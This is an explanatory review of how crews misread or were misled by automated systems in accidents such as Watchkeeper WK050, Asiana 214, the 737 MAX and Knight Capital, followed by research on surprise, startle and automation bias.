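The British Army lost Watchkeeper WK050, an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, on 13 June 2018 while its crew were training at West Wales Airport. Its automatic take-off and landing system flew the approach while two pilots watched from a ground control station, with an instructor, a spare pilot and a person keeping the log. Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022), in *Maritime autonomous surface ships*, reconstructed the crew's decisions from the Defence Safety Authority's accident report, with help from four specialists.

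The first pilot decided to land early because crosswind gusts had reached 15 knots and the aircraft might need several attempts. The first pilot located the manual abort button and told the second pilot that they would not intentionally abort the landing manually. The first pilot read out each stage of the landing from the aircraft's status display, while the second watched for warnings and followed the video from the aircraft's camera. Before touchdown, the second pilot turned the camera backwards, a standard precaution against insects and debris.

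After touchdown, the landing system should have registered contact and shown "ground contact", then "free roll". If it registers no contact within a set period, it aborts the landing, powers up the engine and climbs away for another attempt. On this landing, the wheels touched the runway but the system did not register it. Watchkeeper WK031 had earlier had the opposite failure. FlightGlobal reported that its computer registered a touchdown while the aircraft was still in the air.

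The crew had several reasons to think WK050 was on the ground. Air traffic control reported that it had touched the runway, though farther along than planned. The aircraft then drifted to the right, as aircraft had done on earlier landings there. The second pilot first called the drift as left, perhaps because the camera was facing backwards, then corrected the call. When the video showed grass, the crew concluded the aircraft had run off the runway. The grass looked stationary to them.

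The last nine seconds went as follows, counting from the moment of the automatic abort.

| Time | What happened | Mode of the landing system | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 seconds | The crew saw the aircraft deviating from the runway | Waiting for ground contact | Landing, or already down |
| 0 | The system registered no ground contact in the time allowed | Aborting and climbing away | Down on the grass |
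| +4 seconds | The first pilot pressed the manual abort button, with no effect | Aborting and climbing away | Down on the grass |
| +6 seconds | The first pilot cut the engine | Climb ended by the loss of power | Down on the grass |

Lynch and colleagues put the manual abort four seconds after the automatic one in their summary, but two seconds after it in their detailed account. Four seconds is more likely, because they also write that the engine cut came two seconds after the manual abort, and four plus two matches the six seconds they say the crew had between the missed ground contact and the decision to cut.

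According to BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals*, a £6 million drone glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond its landing point after its crew cut the engine at 40 feet. The official report named the engine cut as the cause. If the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed its climb and been ready for another approach.

A small version of Degani and Heymann's check shows where the crew's belief about the landing system stopped matching its actual state. In this version, the system has four possible states: approaching, waiting for ground contact, rolling, and climbing away. The crew's belief is correct at first, as the system moves from "approaching" to "waiting for ground contact". Air traffic control then reports a touchdown, and the crew believes the system is in "rolling". The system responds only to its own sensors, so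 it stays in "waiting for ground contact".

If the sensors then register contact, the system moves to "rolling" and the crew are right again, so the mismatch has done no harm. If the time runs out, it moves to "climbing away", and if the crew miss the alert, the pair becomes (climbing away, rolling), which is an error state. Climbing away and rolling need opposite treatment, because cutting the engine can help to stop an aircraft on the ground but will bring down one in the air. The manual abort button also exposes an augmenting state, since the first pilot expected it to change something when the system was already aborting.

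But the result depends on the words "should the crew miss the alert". An analyst who assumed that pilots see every message on the status display would conclude that the crew believed the aircraft was "climbing away", and would pass the design. To find the problem, the analyst has to run the check again without the alert. The analyst also has to remove the flight mode, altitude, climb rate and artificial horizon, because Lynch and colleagues note that the crew could have seen the climb from these too. The crew missed all these signs together because they were looking at the video, so an analyst who treated them as separate safeguards would wrongly think the chance of missing them all was tiny.

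An outsider also cannot build a precise model of this landing system, because the Ministry of Defence (2019) withheld some technical details to protect a contractor's commercial interests when it released the accident report under freedom of information law. The manufacturer could do the full check, and could include the touchdown report from air traffic control, which an engineer modelling only the aircraft and its display might leave out.

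The crew believed they had to cut the engine quickly, because they knew from earlier trials that a Watchkeeper loses speed much faster on grass than on a runway. The first pilot announced the abort and the engine cut together, and the spare pilot immediately repeated "engine cut". The lack of response to the abort button therefore probably did not prompt the decision to cut the engine, but it did nothing to correct that decision either.

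The accident report listed the crew's loss of situation awareness as a causal factor and the status display as a contributory one, because the alert was not prominent. Lynch and colleagues suggest a larger alert or one with a sound. They also suggest switching off the video during landing or training pilots in when to use it, because the camera was meant for reconnaissance and was not designed to support landing decisions. A sound would have helped only if, within six seconds, the crew had recognised it and believed it over the video image of grass.

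### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck the seawall short of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) traces the loss of speed to a mode change that none of the pilots noticed.

The radio signal that marks the descent path was out of service, so the crew were making a visual approach in clear weather. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777 and had an instructor in the other seat. The aircraft was too high, so the captain chose the autopilot mode "flight level change" to descend faster. But the crew had set the autopilot's target altitude to 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was already below that. The autopilot therefore started a climb, and the autothrottle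 added power.

The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. With that combination of settings, moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it stayed on but no longer moved the levers to maintain speed. The captain had wanted less thrust for the moment and had not meant to give up automatic speed control. The label on the display changed, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit, including the instructor, mentioned it.

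At 500 feet the aircraft was close to the right path and had just slowed to its target speed of 137 knots, so a glance at the speed alone would have shown the correct number. But the engines were at idle, the speed was still falling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed about 700. The airline's rules required the crew to abandon an approach in this condition. The crew recognised that they were low and slow at about 200 feet, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft no longer could.

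The captain believed that the autothrottle would prevent the speed from falling too low. This was usually true on the 777, where the autothrottle can engage by itself if the speed drops too far, but this protection does not work in HOLD. In Degani and Heymann's terms, the captain's mental model had one state, "autothrottle on, speed protected", where the aircraft had two, one with the protection and one without. The model would have been right on almost every flight, so the captain had little chance to learn from experience that it was wrong.

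Better pilots might also have made the same mistake. The same behaviour had surprised an FAA test pilot during flight tests of the Boeing 787, which uses similar logic. But the crew of flight 214 could have saved the aircraft without knowing about HOLD if they had watched the speed indicator, as pilots are supposed to do on a visual approach.

Boeing told the Board that the aircraft had worked as designed. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to watch the speed, but argued that the autothrottle's logic and the late warning had contributed. The Board's probable cause mostly concerned the crew: the badly managed descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, the poor monitoring of airspeed and the late attempt to climb away. It also listed contributing factors, including the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot and their inadequate description in Boeing's documents and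 Asiana's training, which had made a mode error more likely.

### The F-35A at Eielson

The crew of flight 214 could have recovered if they had noticed the mode change sooner, but the pilot of a US Air Force F-35A had no such chance on 28 January 2025. The fighter had taken off from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska in freezing weather, with water in the hydraulic fluid of its landing gear. The water froze, and the nose wheel would not retract properly. When the pilot lowered the gear again, the wheel pointed to the left.

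The pilot worked through the checklists, then circled near the base for about 50 minutes while on a conference call with engineers from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer. They decided to try to straighten the nose wheel with a touch-and-go, in which the pilot would briefly put the main wheels on the runway and take off again. The first attempt failed, and the pilot tried a second.

An F-35 uses sensors in its landing gear to determine whether it is on the ground, and its flight control software follows a different set of rules, or control law, on the ground than in the air. After the second touch-and-go, ice kept the main landing gear legs from extending fully. The sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, so the software switched to the on-ground control law while the aircraft was flying. The pilot could not control it and ejected safely. The aircraft, worth nearly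 $200 million, was destroyed.

In their 2025 report, Air Force accident investigators attributed the crash to the frozen landing gear and the resulting switch of control law. They listed decisions made during the flight, including those on the conference call, as contributing factors. Lockheed Martin had warned in an April 2024 maintenance newsletter that problems with these sensors in extreme cold could make the aircraft hard to control. The investigators wrote that if the people on the call had consulted the newsletter, they would likely have recommended a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection instead of the second touch-and-go.

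That judgement has the benefit of hindsight. The people on the call were trying to fix a crooked nose wheel, and the newsletter concerned a different part of the landing gear. But they had far more time than the Watchkeeper crew, and specialists to help them. They needed to ask what the flight control software would do if the main gear also froze, since that could happen at each touchdown. A clearer mode label in the cockpit would have made little difference, because the aircraft was already out of control by the time it appeared. Information about the mode change would have been useful during the call, when a full-stop landing was still possible.

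## Actions the operator did not command, and alarms that do not explain them

The control software of the F-35A at Eielson behaved as it should for an aircraft on the ground, but the aircraft was flying. Any automated system that acts on sensor readings can fail this way, because one wrong reading can make it respond to a situation that does not exist, even if its logic is sound and nearly all its parts work.

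The operator then has to counteract the system while finding out why it is misbehaving, and each task interferes with the other. A pilot who is pulling hard on the control column has little attention left for a checklist, and may let the nose drop while looking down to read one. Alarms may not help with the diagnosis, because one bad sensor often feeds several systems, and each may raise an alarm about its own symptom without identifying the sensor.

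Some human factors researchers call such automation "wrong, strong and silent". It is wrong about the situation, and strong because its designers gave it the authority to move the controls. It is silent because nothing tells the crew which system is acting or why, even if the cockpit is full of noise.

### Startle and surprise

Two reactions, startle and surprise, can impair an operator at such a moment. Startle is a reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. The reflex begins within about a tenth of a second, with a blink and a tensing of the body, and stress follows if the threat persists. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expected and what they observe. Thunder can startle a pilot who expected the storm, and a slow, quiet loss of altitude can cause surprise without startle.

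A surprised pilot has to revise their understanding of the situation before the right procedure comes to mind, so even a pilot who knows the procedure well can fail to use it.

In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested how 18 airline pilots responded to a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off in a Boeing 747 simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2015) reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as they had in training, but often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways. Geven's explanation was that pilots know what is coming in standard drills, so they never practise recognising an emergency.

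*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* points out that surprise, startle or both could have caused the poorer performance in the experiment, and the researchers took no physiological measurements that might have helped to tell the two reactions apart.

A later experiment came closer to isolating the effect of surprise. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) put 20 airline pilots through the same simulated stall twice. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover, which all 20 had just practised. In one run, they knew the stall would come as they passed a landmark. In the other, they believed the stall exercises were over and they were now in a study of spatial disorientation, and the stall began while they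 were looking away from the instruments to rate how sick they felt. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

| Part of the recovery procedure | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
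| Use trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot did better in the unexpected stall than in the expected one. Pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 out of 10 in the expected stall and 8.4 in the unexpected one, while startle rose only from 1.2 to 4.3. Their anxiety did not differ significantly between the two, so stress is unlikely to explain most of the difference in performance.

When surprised, the pilots also took about two seconds longer to respond, partly because they had to look back at the instruments. All 20 recovered safely, losing on average only 186 feet more than in the expected stall. Several had trouble even with the expected stall, and Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fully trained pilots would have resisted the effect.

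Startle seems to do a different kind of harm by slowing pilots' responses. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 professional pilots flew eight short scenarios while listening to numbers and pressing a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. The more startled a pilot was by an event, the more slowly they answered. Surprise had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for startle and for differences between pilots and scenarios.

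This does not contradict the stall experiment, because sorting numbers measures spare mental capacity, not whether a pilot finds the right procedure. The effect was also small. Each extra point on a five-point startle scale added 49 milliseconds to a response, whereas having to control the aircraft after an engine failure added 257. In one scenario, a bird hit a sensor and set off a false stall alarm that sounded continuously. The pilots only had to keep flying normally, but their answers slowed about as much as in the scenarios where they had to struggle to control the aircraft. A false alarm that cannot be switched off may therefore take up a crew's attention even if they don't act on it.

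In later simulator research, pilots handled an unexpected situation better if their training had been unpredictable and varied. Such training helps pilots recognise faults, but only in systems they know exist.

### The 737 MAX and its hidden function

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions their housings tend to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked when Boeing first delivered the aircraft.

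MCAS could operate when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If a sensor on the side of the nose showed too high an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse this with a switch on the control wheel. But if the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

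With a good sensor, lowering the nose brings the reading down and MCAS stops. A sensor stuck at a high value breaks that loop, because nothing the aircraft does will lower the reading, and MCAS used only one sensor at a time. The crew then have to undo each input completely. If they reverse a fraction r of every input, then after n inputs the aircraft is out of trim by

n(1 − r)

full inputs. A crew who reverse 90 per cent each time are a whole input behind after ten rounds. They also have only about five seconds after each correction in which to think about anything else.

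The same faulty reading set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook noisily to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display no longer matched the first officer's, which triggered "IAS DISAGREE" and "ALT DISAGREE" alerts. Each warning had its own checklist or response, and none mentioned trim. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors would have pointed to the cause, but it did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet.

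When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement of the trim, pull back on the column, trim the aircraft and, if the movement continued, follow the procedure for a "runaway stabilizer". In that procedure, the pilots turn off the electric trim with two cutout switches and trim by turning a wheel by hand. These assumptions followed FAA guidance, and Boeing relied on them to class the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

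Pilots had tested the hazard in a simulator, but Boeing's engineers simulated only the movement of the stabilizer, not the faulty sensor. The pilots in the test therefore faced a single symptom with an obvious remedy, without a shaking control column or disagreeing instruments.

### Three flights with the same fault

Three crews are known to have met the whole set of symptoms. The first took off from Denpasar for Jakarta in a Lion Air 737 MAX on 28 October 2018, with the left sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook from liftoff until the end of the flight. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down several times. They reversed the trim each time, and eventually noticed that the aircraft was trimming by itself. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, then turned it back on to see what would happen. The problem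 returned almost at once, so the captain turned the electric trim off again and left it off, and the crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand with the wheel.

The crew had found by trial which switches stopped the trouble, and they did not need to know about MCAS to do so. But they did not know the cause, so they could not report it. The captain told an engineer that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light for another system had come on. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the record of defects was incomplete and that the fault remained in the aircraft.

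The aircraft's next flight, Lion Air 610, took off the following morning with a different crew. They got the same warnings, and the first officer asked a controller to tell them their altitude and speed. When they raised the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down and they trimmed it up again. They then lowered the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, but they had no means of knowing why this worked, and they raised the flaps again. Over the next six minutes, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew reversed each input until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, and all 189 people aboard died.

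On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described the effects of a faulty angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim, and instructed pilots to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one, and the captain's column began to shake. When MCAS first trimmed the nose down, the captain reversed only part of the input. After MCAS trimmed the nose down again, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the new instructions required. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling hard on the column to hold the nose up. The engines were still near take-off power and the aircraft was accelerating, which increased the force of the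 air on the stabilizer and made the manual trim wheel harder to turn.

The flight recorder shows that about 32 seconds before the crash the electric trim briefly moved nose-up twice, which suggests that the crew had turned it back on. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people aboard.

### Could the crews have recovered?

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributed the accident to repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS. According to SKYbrary's summary, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the report concluded that the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure or training. The case for blaming the design extends beyond the failure of one sensor. Boeing gave MCAS strong control over the aircraft, let it act again after the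 pilots had overruled it, and did not tell them it existed. The remedy introduced after the first accident then took away the only trim the crew of flight 302 were strong enough to use.

The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the statement of cause, but disputed the claim that MCAS had made the aircraft unrecoverable. In comments it took the unusual step of publishing itself, the NTSB (2022) said the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. Investigators who agree cite the high thrust and the return of the electric trim. John Lauber, a former Board member, told AviationPros in *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that the report should have explored more fully why the crew failed to take meaningful action.

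The crew who landed at Jakarta are the best evidence that a recovery was possible, and they did not know about MCAS or the later instructions. But they were lucky that a third, off-duty pilot was travelling in the cockpit and could watch the instruments while the other two flew. They also reversed the trim well enough at the start that, after cutting it off, they could trim by hand with the wheel.

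Even so, they did not react as Boeing had assumed, and went through several rounds of unexplained trim before using the switches. The NTSB's 2019 report found that all three crews responded differently and that none responded as the safety assessment had assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would recover, but they show that a manufacturer could not rely on an immediate and correct response. A procedure was available on all three flights, but the alarms gave the crews poor guidance on when to use it.

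The Indonesian investigators, KNKT, also found fault with several parties. They told the victims' families that Boeing's assumptions had been consistent with industry guidelines but wrong, and that the lack of guidance on MCAS had made it harder for the crew to respond (*Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash*, The Jakarta Post, 2019). The slides they showed the families also listed deficiencies in the crew's communication and manual flying (*Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*, NDTV).

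The NTSB recommended that safety assessments include every alert that a failure could set off, and that aircraft have diagnostic tools to show pilots which action to take first. Boeing's main change to the software was to limit MCAS. It announced that the system would operate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to an erroneous reading, and would never move the stabilizer so far that pilots could not overcome it with the column. These limits do not depend on the crew diagnosing the problem better, and they give pilots much more time to find out what is wrong.

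### Air France flight 447

On Air France flight 447, the aircraft followed the pilot's commands, but its warnings and displays gave misleading signs of whether those commands were right. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the normal protection against a stall.

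The crew needed only to hold a suitable pitch and thrust until the readings recovered, which took about a minute. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped, although the stall was getting deeper, because it needed a valid angle-of-attack reading and the aircraft's computers treated those readings as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. The designers did not expect an airliner to fly that slowly. When the co-pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who judged each action by whether it silenced the alarm would therefore have learned to keep the nose up.

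The flight director, a pair of bars on each pilot's main display that show which way to steer, added to the confusion. The bars vanished when the computers lost valid data and reappeared several times when valid data returned. At times they indicated that the pilots should raise the nose. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, could not establish whether the co-pilot followed the bars, but thought they might have led the crew to believe their actions were correct.

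The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the crew faced several conflicting indications, without a continuous stall warning to help them interpret these. They never said that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea less than three minutes after the captain's return, killing all 228 people aboard.

The Board's 2019 report on the 737 MAX compares how the crews responded to alerts on flight 447 and in the Boeing accidents. The BEA had found that a succession of failure messages did not help the crew of flight 447 identify the blocked probes or connect the messages with a procedure. The messages listed functions the aircraft had lost, and the crew had to infer a common cause. The BEA recommended that European regulators study a dedicated warning to make such situations easier to understand.

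Contradictory signs explain only part of the accident. The co-pilot pulled the nose up in the first seconds, before the stall warning began its misleading pattern, possibly because he was startled or wanted to correct a small loss of altitude. The contradictions matter more for the minutes that followed, when the crew could still have corrected the mistake.

### Qantas flight 72

Eight months earlier, on 7 October 2008, the crew of another Airbus A330 landed safely after false stall warnings and two uncommanded dives. Qantas flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people aboard when one of the three units that supply air data to the aircraft's computers began to send bursts of false values. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received stall and overspeed warnings along with a stream of fault messages.

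About two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the nose down to protect the aircraft from a stall that did not exist. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but for a moment the aircraft did not respond. It lost 650 feet before the crew recovered. Less than three minutes later, it dived again and lost 400 feet. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts. Twelve people were seriously injured.

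The A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, whereas Boeing's MCAS relied on one. The A330's computers compared the readings, and if one jumped away from the others, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another false value arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as real. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigated, knew of no other dive caused this way in more than 28 million flight hours by A330s and A340s.

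Neither the crew nor the airline engineers they contacted during the flight could work out what was wrong. The pilots could not clear the fault messages and did not know whether the aircraft would dive again. They flew by hand, diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

Their skill was important, but their situation was also less demanding than that of the MCAS crews. Each false command ended within seconds and the captain then had normal control, whereas MCAS left the stabilizer out of position until somebody moved it back. After the second dive, the flight controls changed to a mode without the protection that had caused the dives. The crew also had far more height in which to recover. A dive of 650 feet at 37,000 feet injured people in the cabin, but the same dive just after take-off might have destroyed the aircraft.

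Height alone cannot be the explanation, because the crew of flight 447 started almost as high. The Qantas crew could also judge their warnings more easily. A stall warning means the aircraft is flying too slowly or with its nose too high, and an overspeed warning means it is flying too fast, so the two together suggested a fault in the data. The aircraft also behaved normally between dives. On flight 447 the stall warning was correct, and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up.

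No simple rule about trusting stall warnings would have served every crew, because the warnings were false on Qantas flight 72 and the three 737 MAX flights but true on Air France flight 447. Each crew could have checked the warning against the position of the nose, the engine thrust and other instruments. Setting the nose and thrust to known values would have been a sensible first step either way, since it keeps an aircraft flying while the crew look for the cause. On the 737 MAX, the crews also had to stop the trim.

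### Knight Capital

Unlike pilots, who cannot switch off the whole aircraft while they look for a fault, staff at a trading firm can usually disconnect a faulty program from the market. But on 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, tried to repair a faulty program while it was still trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened.

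Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to stock exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on the router's servers to prepare for a new trading programme, but missed one of the eight. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the software flag that had once switched on Power Peg, so an order with that flag started the old function when it reached the missed server.

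Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. After the change, Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was filled. Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the router.

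From about 8:01 that morning, the system sent 97 automatic e-mails to a group of staff, mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had time to act before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them, so nobody did.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large and growing position in one of the firm's accounts and realised something was wrong, but they did not know what. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace where the trades came from. The monitoring program did not show the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Its reports that morning were inaccurate.

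The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That code had kept Power Peg from running on those servers, so further orders now started Power Peg there as well. If orders were spread evenly, the share reaching a faulty server rose from one in eight to all of them. It was reasonable to suspect the new code, since a fault that appears just after a software update often comes from the update.

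In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million. The team's response made the losses worse, but the order does not give separate figures for the losses before and after the removal.

The staff would have done better to disconnect the router first. Suppose that a fault costs g a minute, that finding it takes D minutes and that a shutdown costs S. Stopping before the diagnosis is cheaper when

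gD > S.

At $10 million a minute, a five-minute diagnosis costs $50 million. The staff did not know g because their monitoring was late and inaccurate, and a shutdown would certainly have lost the firm business. These are reasons to set the shutdown rule beforehand. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC found that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

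The order is better evidence about the software and the firm's controls than about how the staff reasoned. The SEC wrote it to establish breaches of a rule on market access. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first brought under that rule, without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013). The order does not record who decided to remove the code, what other explanations they considered or whether anybody proposed a shutdown. It does identify two inexpensive precautions that could have prevented the losses: having a second person check the installation, and including the error e-mails in the firm's monitoring.

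## Wrong recommendations whose basis is hidden

At Knight Capital, staff had to guess at the fault because nothing on their screens identified it. In other cases, a system can mislead operators by giving them a clear but wrong answer. An air defence computer may label a friendly aircraft as hostile, or a diagnostic program may name the wrong disease. The operator sees the conclusion but not the evidence for it. Acting on such a wrong conclusion is called a commission error.

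Operators may accept a system's clear recommendation instead of searching for evidence themselves, because checking it takes more time and attention. Some do not look at the other evidence at all, and others look but explain away whatever conflicts with the recommendation. Hiding the basis of the recommendation encourages both habits, because operators then have to repeat the whole analysis to test it. If they could see that it rested on one weak signal, they would know where to look for confirmation.

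### What a "hostile" label leaves out

Even a good classifier can be wrong most of the time when it reports something rare. Suppose that 100 of 20,000 aircraft are hostile, and that a classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of the hostile aircraft but also labels 2 per cent of the friendly ones as hostile. It will apply the "hostile" label to 95 hostile aircraft and 398 of the 19,900 friendly ones, so only 95 of its 493 "hostile" labels, or about 19 per cent, will be right.

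In general, if p is the share of aircraft that are hostile, s the share of hostile aircraft that the classifier catches and f the share of friendly aircraft that it mislabels, the chance that a "hostile" label is right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The classifier in the example labels about 98 per cent of all aircraft correctly, so its manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 98 per cent accurate. An operator might easily take that figure as the chance that a "hostile" label is right. If half the aircraft were hostile, the chance really would be about 98 per cent. The label looks the same in both situations, because p depends on which aircraft are flying that day and not on the classifier.

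A second source of evidence helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the classifier's. If another sensor with the same error rates also identifies the aircraft as hostile, the chance that it is hostile rises from 19 to about 92 per cent. If a second display just repeats the classifier's label, the chance stays at 19 per cent. The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty likewise provided no independent evidence.

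Even with a 19 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile, firing can still be the better choice if failing to stop a hostile aircraft would be more than about four times as bad as shooting down a friendly one. But an operator who thinks the label is almost certainly right has no reason to compare those harms, or to use the remaining seconds to look for more evidence.

Institutions can neglect base rates too. Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 local branch managers. The system reported that money was missing, and the Post Office took this as evidence of theft. Very few branch managers steal, so the sudden appearance of hundreds of apparent thieves should have made the Post Office suspect that the system was wrong.

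### Experiments with students and pilots

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared two groups of people on simulated flights, one with a computer that monitored the flight and recommended actions, and one without. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone.

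Half the students had an aid that announced these events and gave directions for responding to them. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions for six others. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could make mistakes and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. When the aid gave wrong directions, students followed them an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student never followed a wrong direction.

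Excessive faith in the aid does not explain these results, because the students thought, on average, that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds, so they could apparently leave the work to the aid even while underestimating it.

The aid nevertheless raised the overall score from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89. With it, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it was silent or wrong. An aid like this would therefore do more harm than good if errors on those 12 events were about twice as serious as errors on the others. If all errors were equally serious and people behaved as these students did, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about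 one event in five.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The experimenters told some that they could check the aid's directions and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every direction.

Neither the prompt nor a second crew member made a significant difference. Students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directions, compared with 3.31 for those told to check and 3.84 for those told only that they could check. Learning about the errors had no effect on how many unannounced events students missed. It may have made them more suspicious of the aid's directions, but they had no direction to question when the aid was silent.

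Professional pilots make similar errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots formally accountable for their performance did not significantly change the results. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues, and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may not have caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

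When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. This matters for accident investigation because a pilot who sincerely reports having seen confirmation of a warning may have seen only the warning.

The form of the advice also matters. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, studied pilots flying in icing conditions. Ice can cause either the wing or the tailplane to stall, and the pilot should lower the nose for a wing stall but raise it for a tailplane stall. A status display shows a condition, such as ice on the tailplane, and leaves the pilot to choose the response. A command display gives an instruction, such as to raise the nose.

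Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than those with neither when the information was accurate, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong information harmed performance most when it came from a command display or when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

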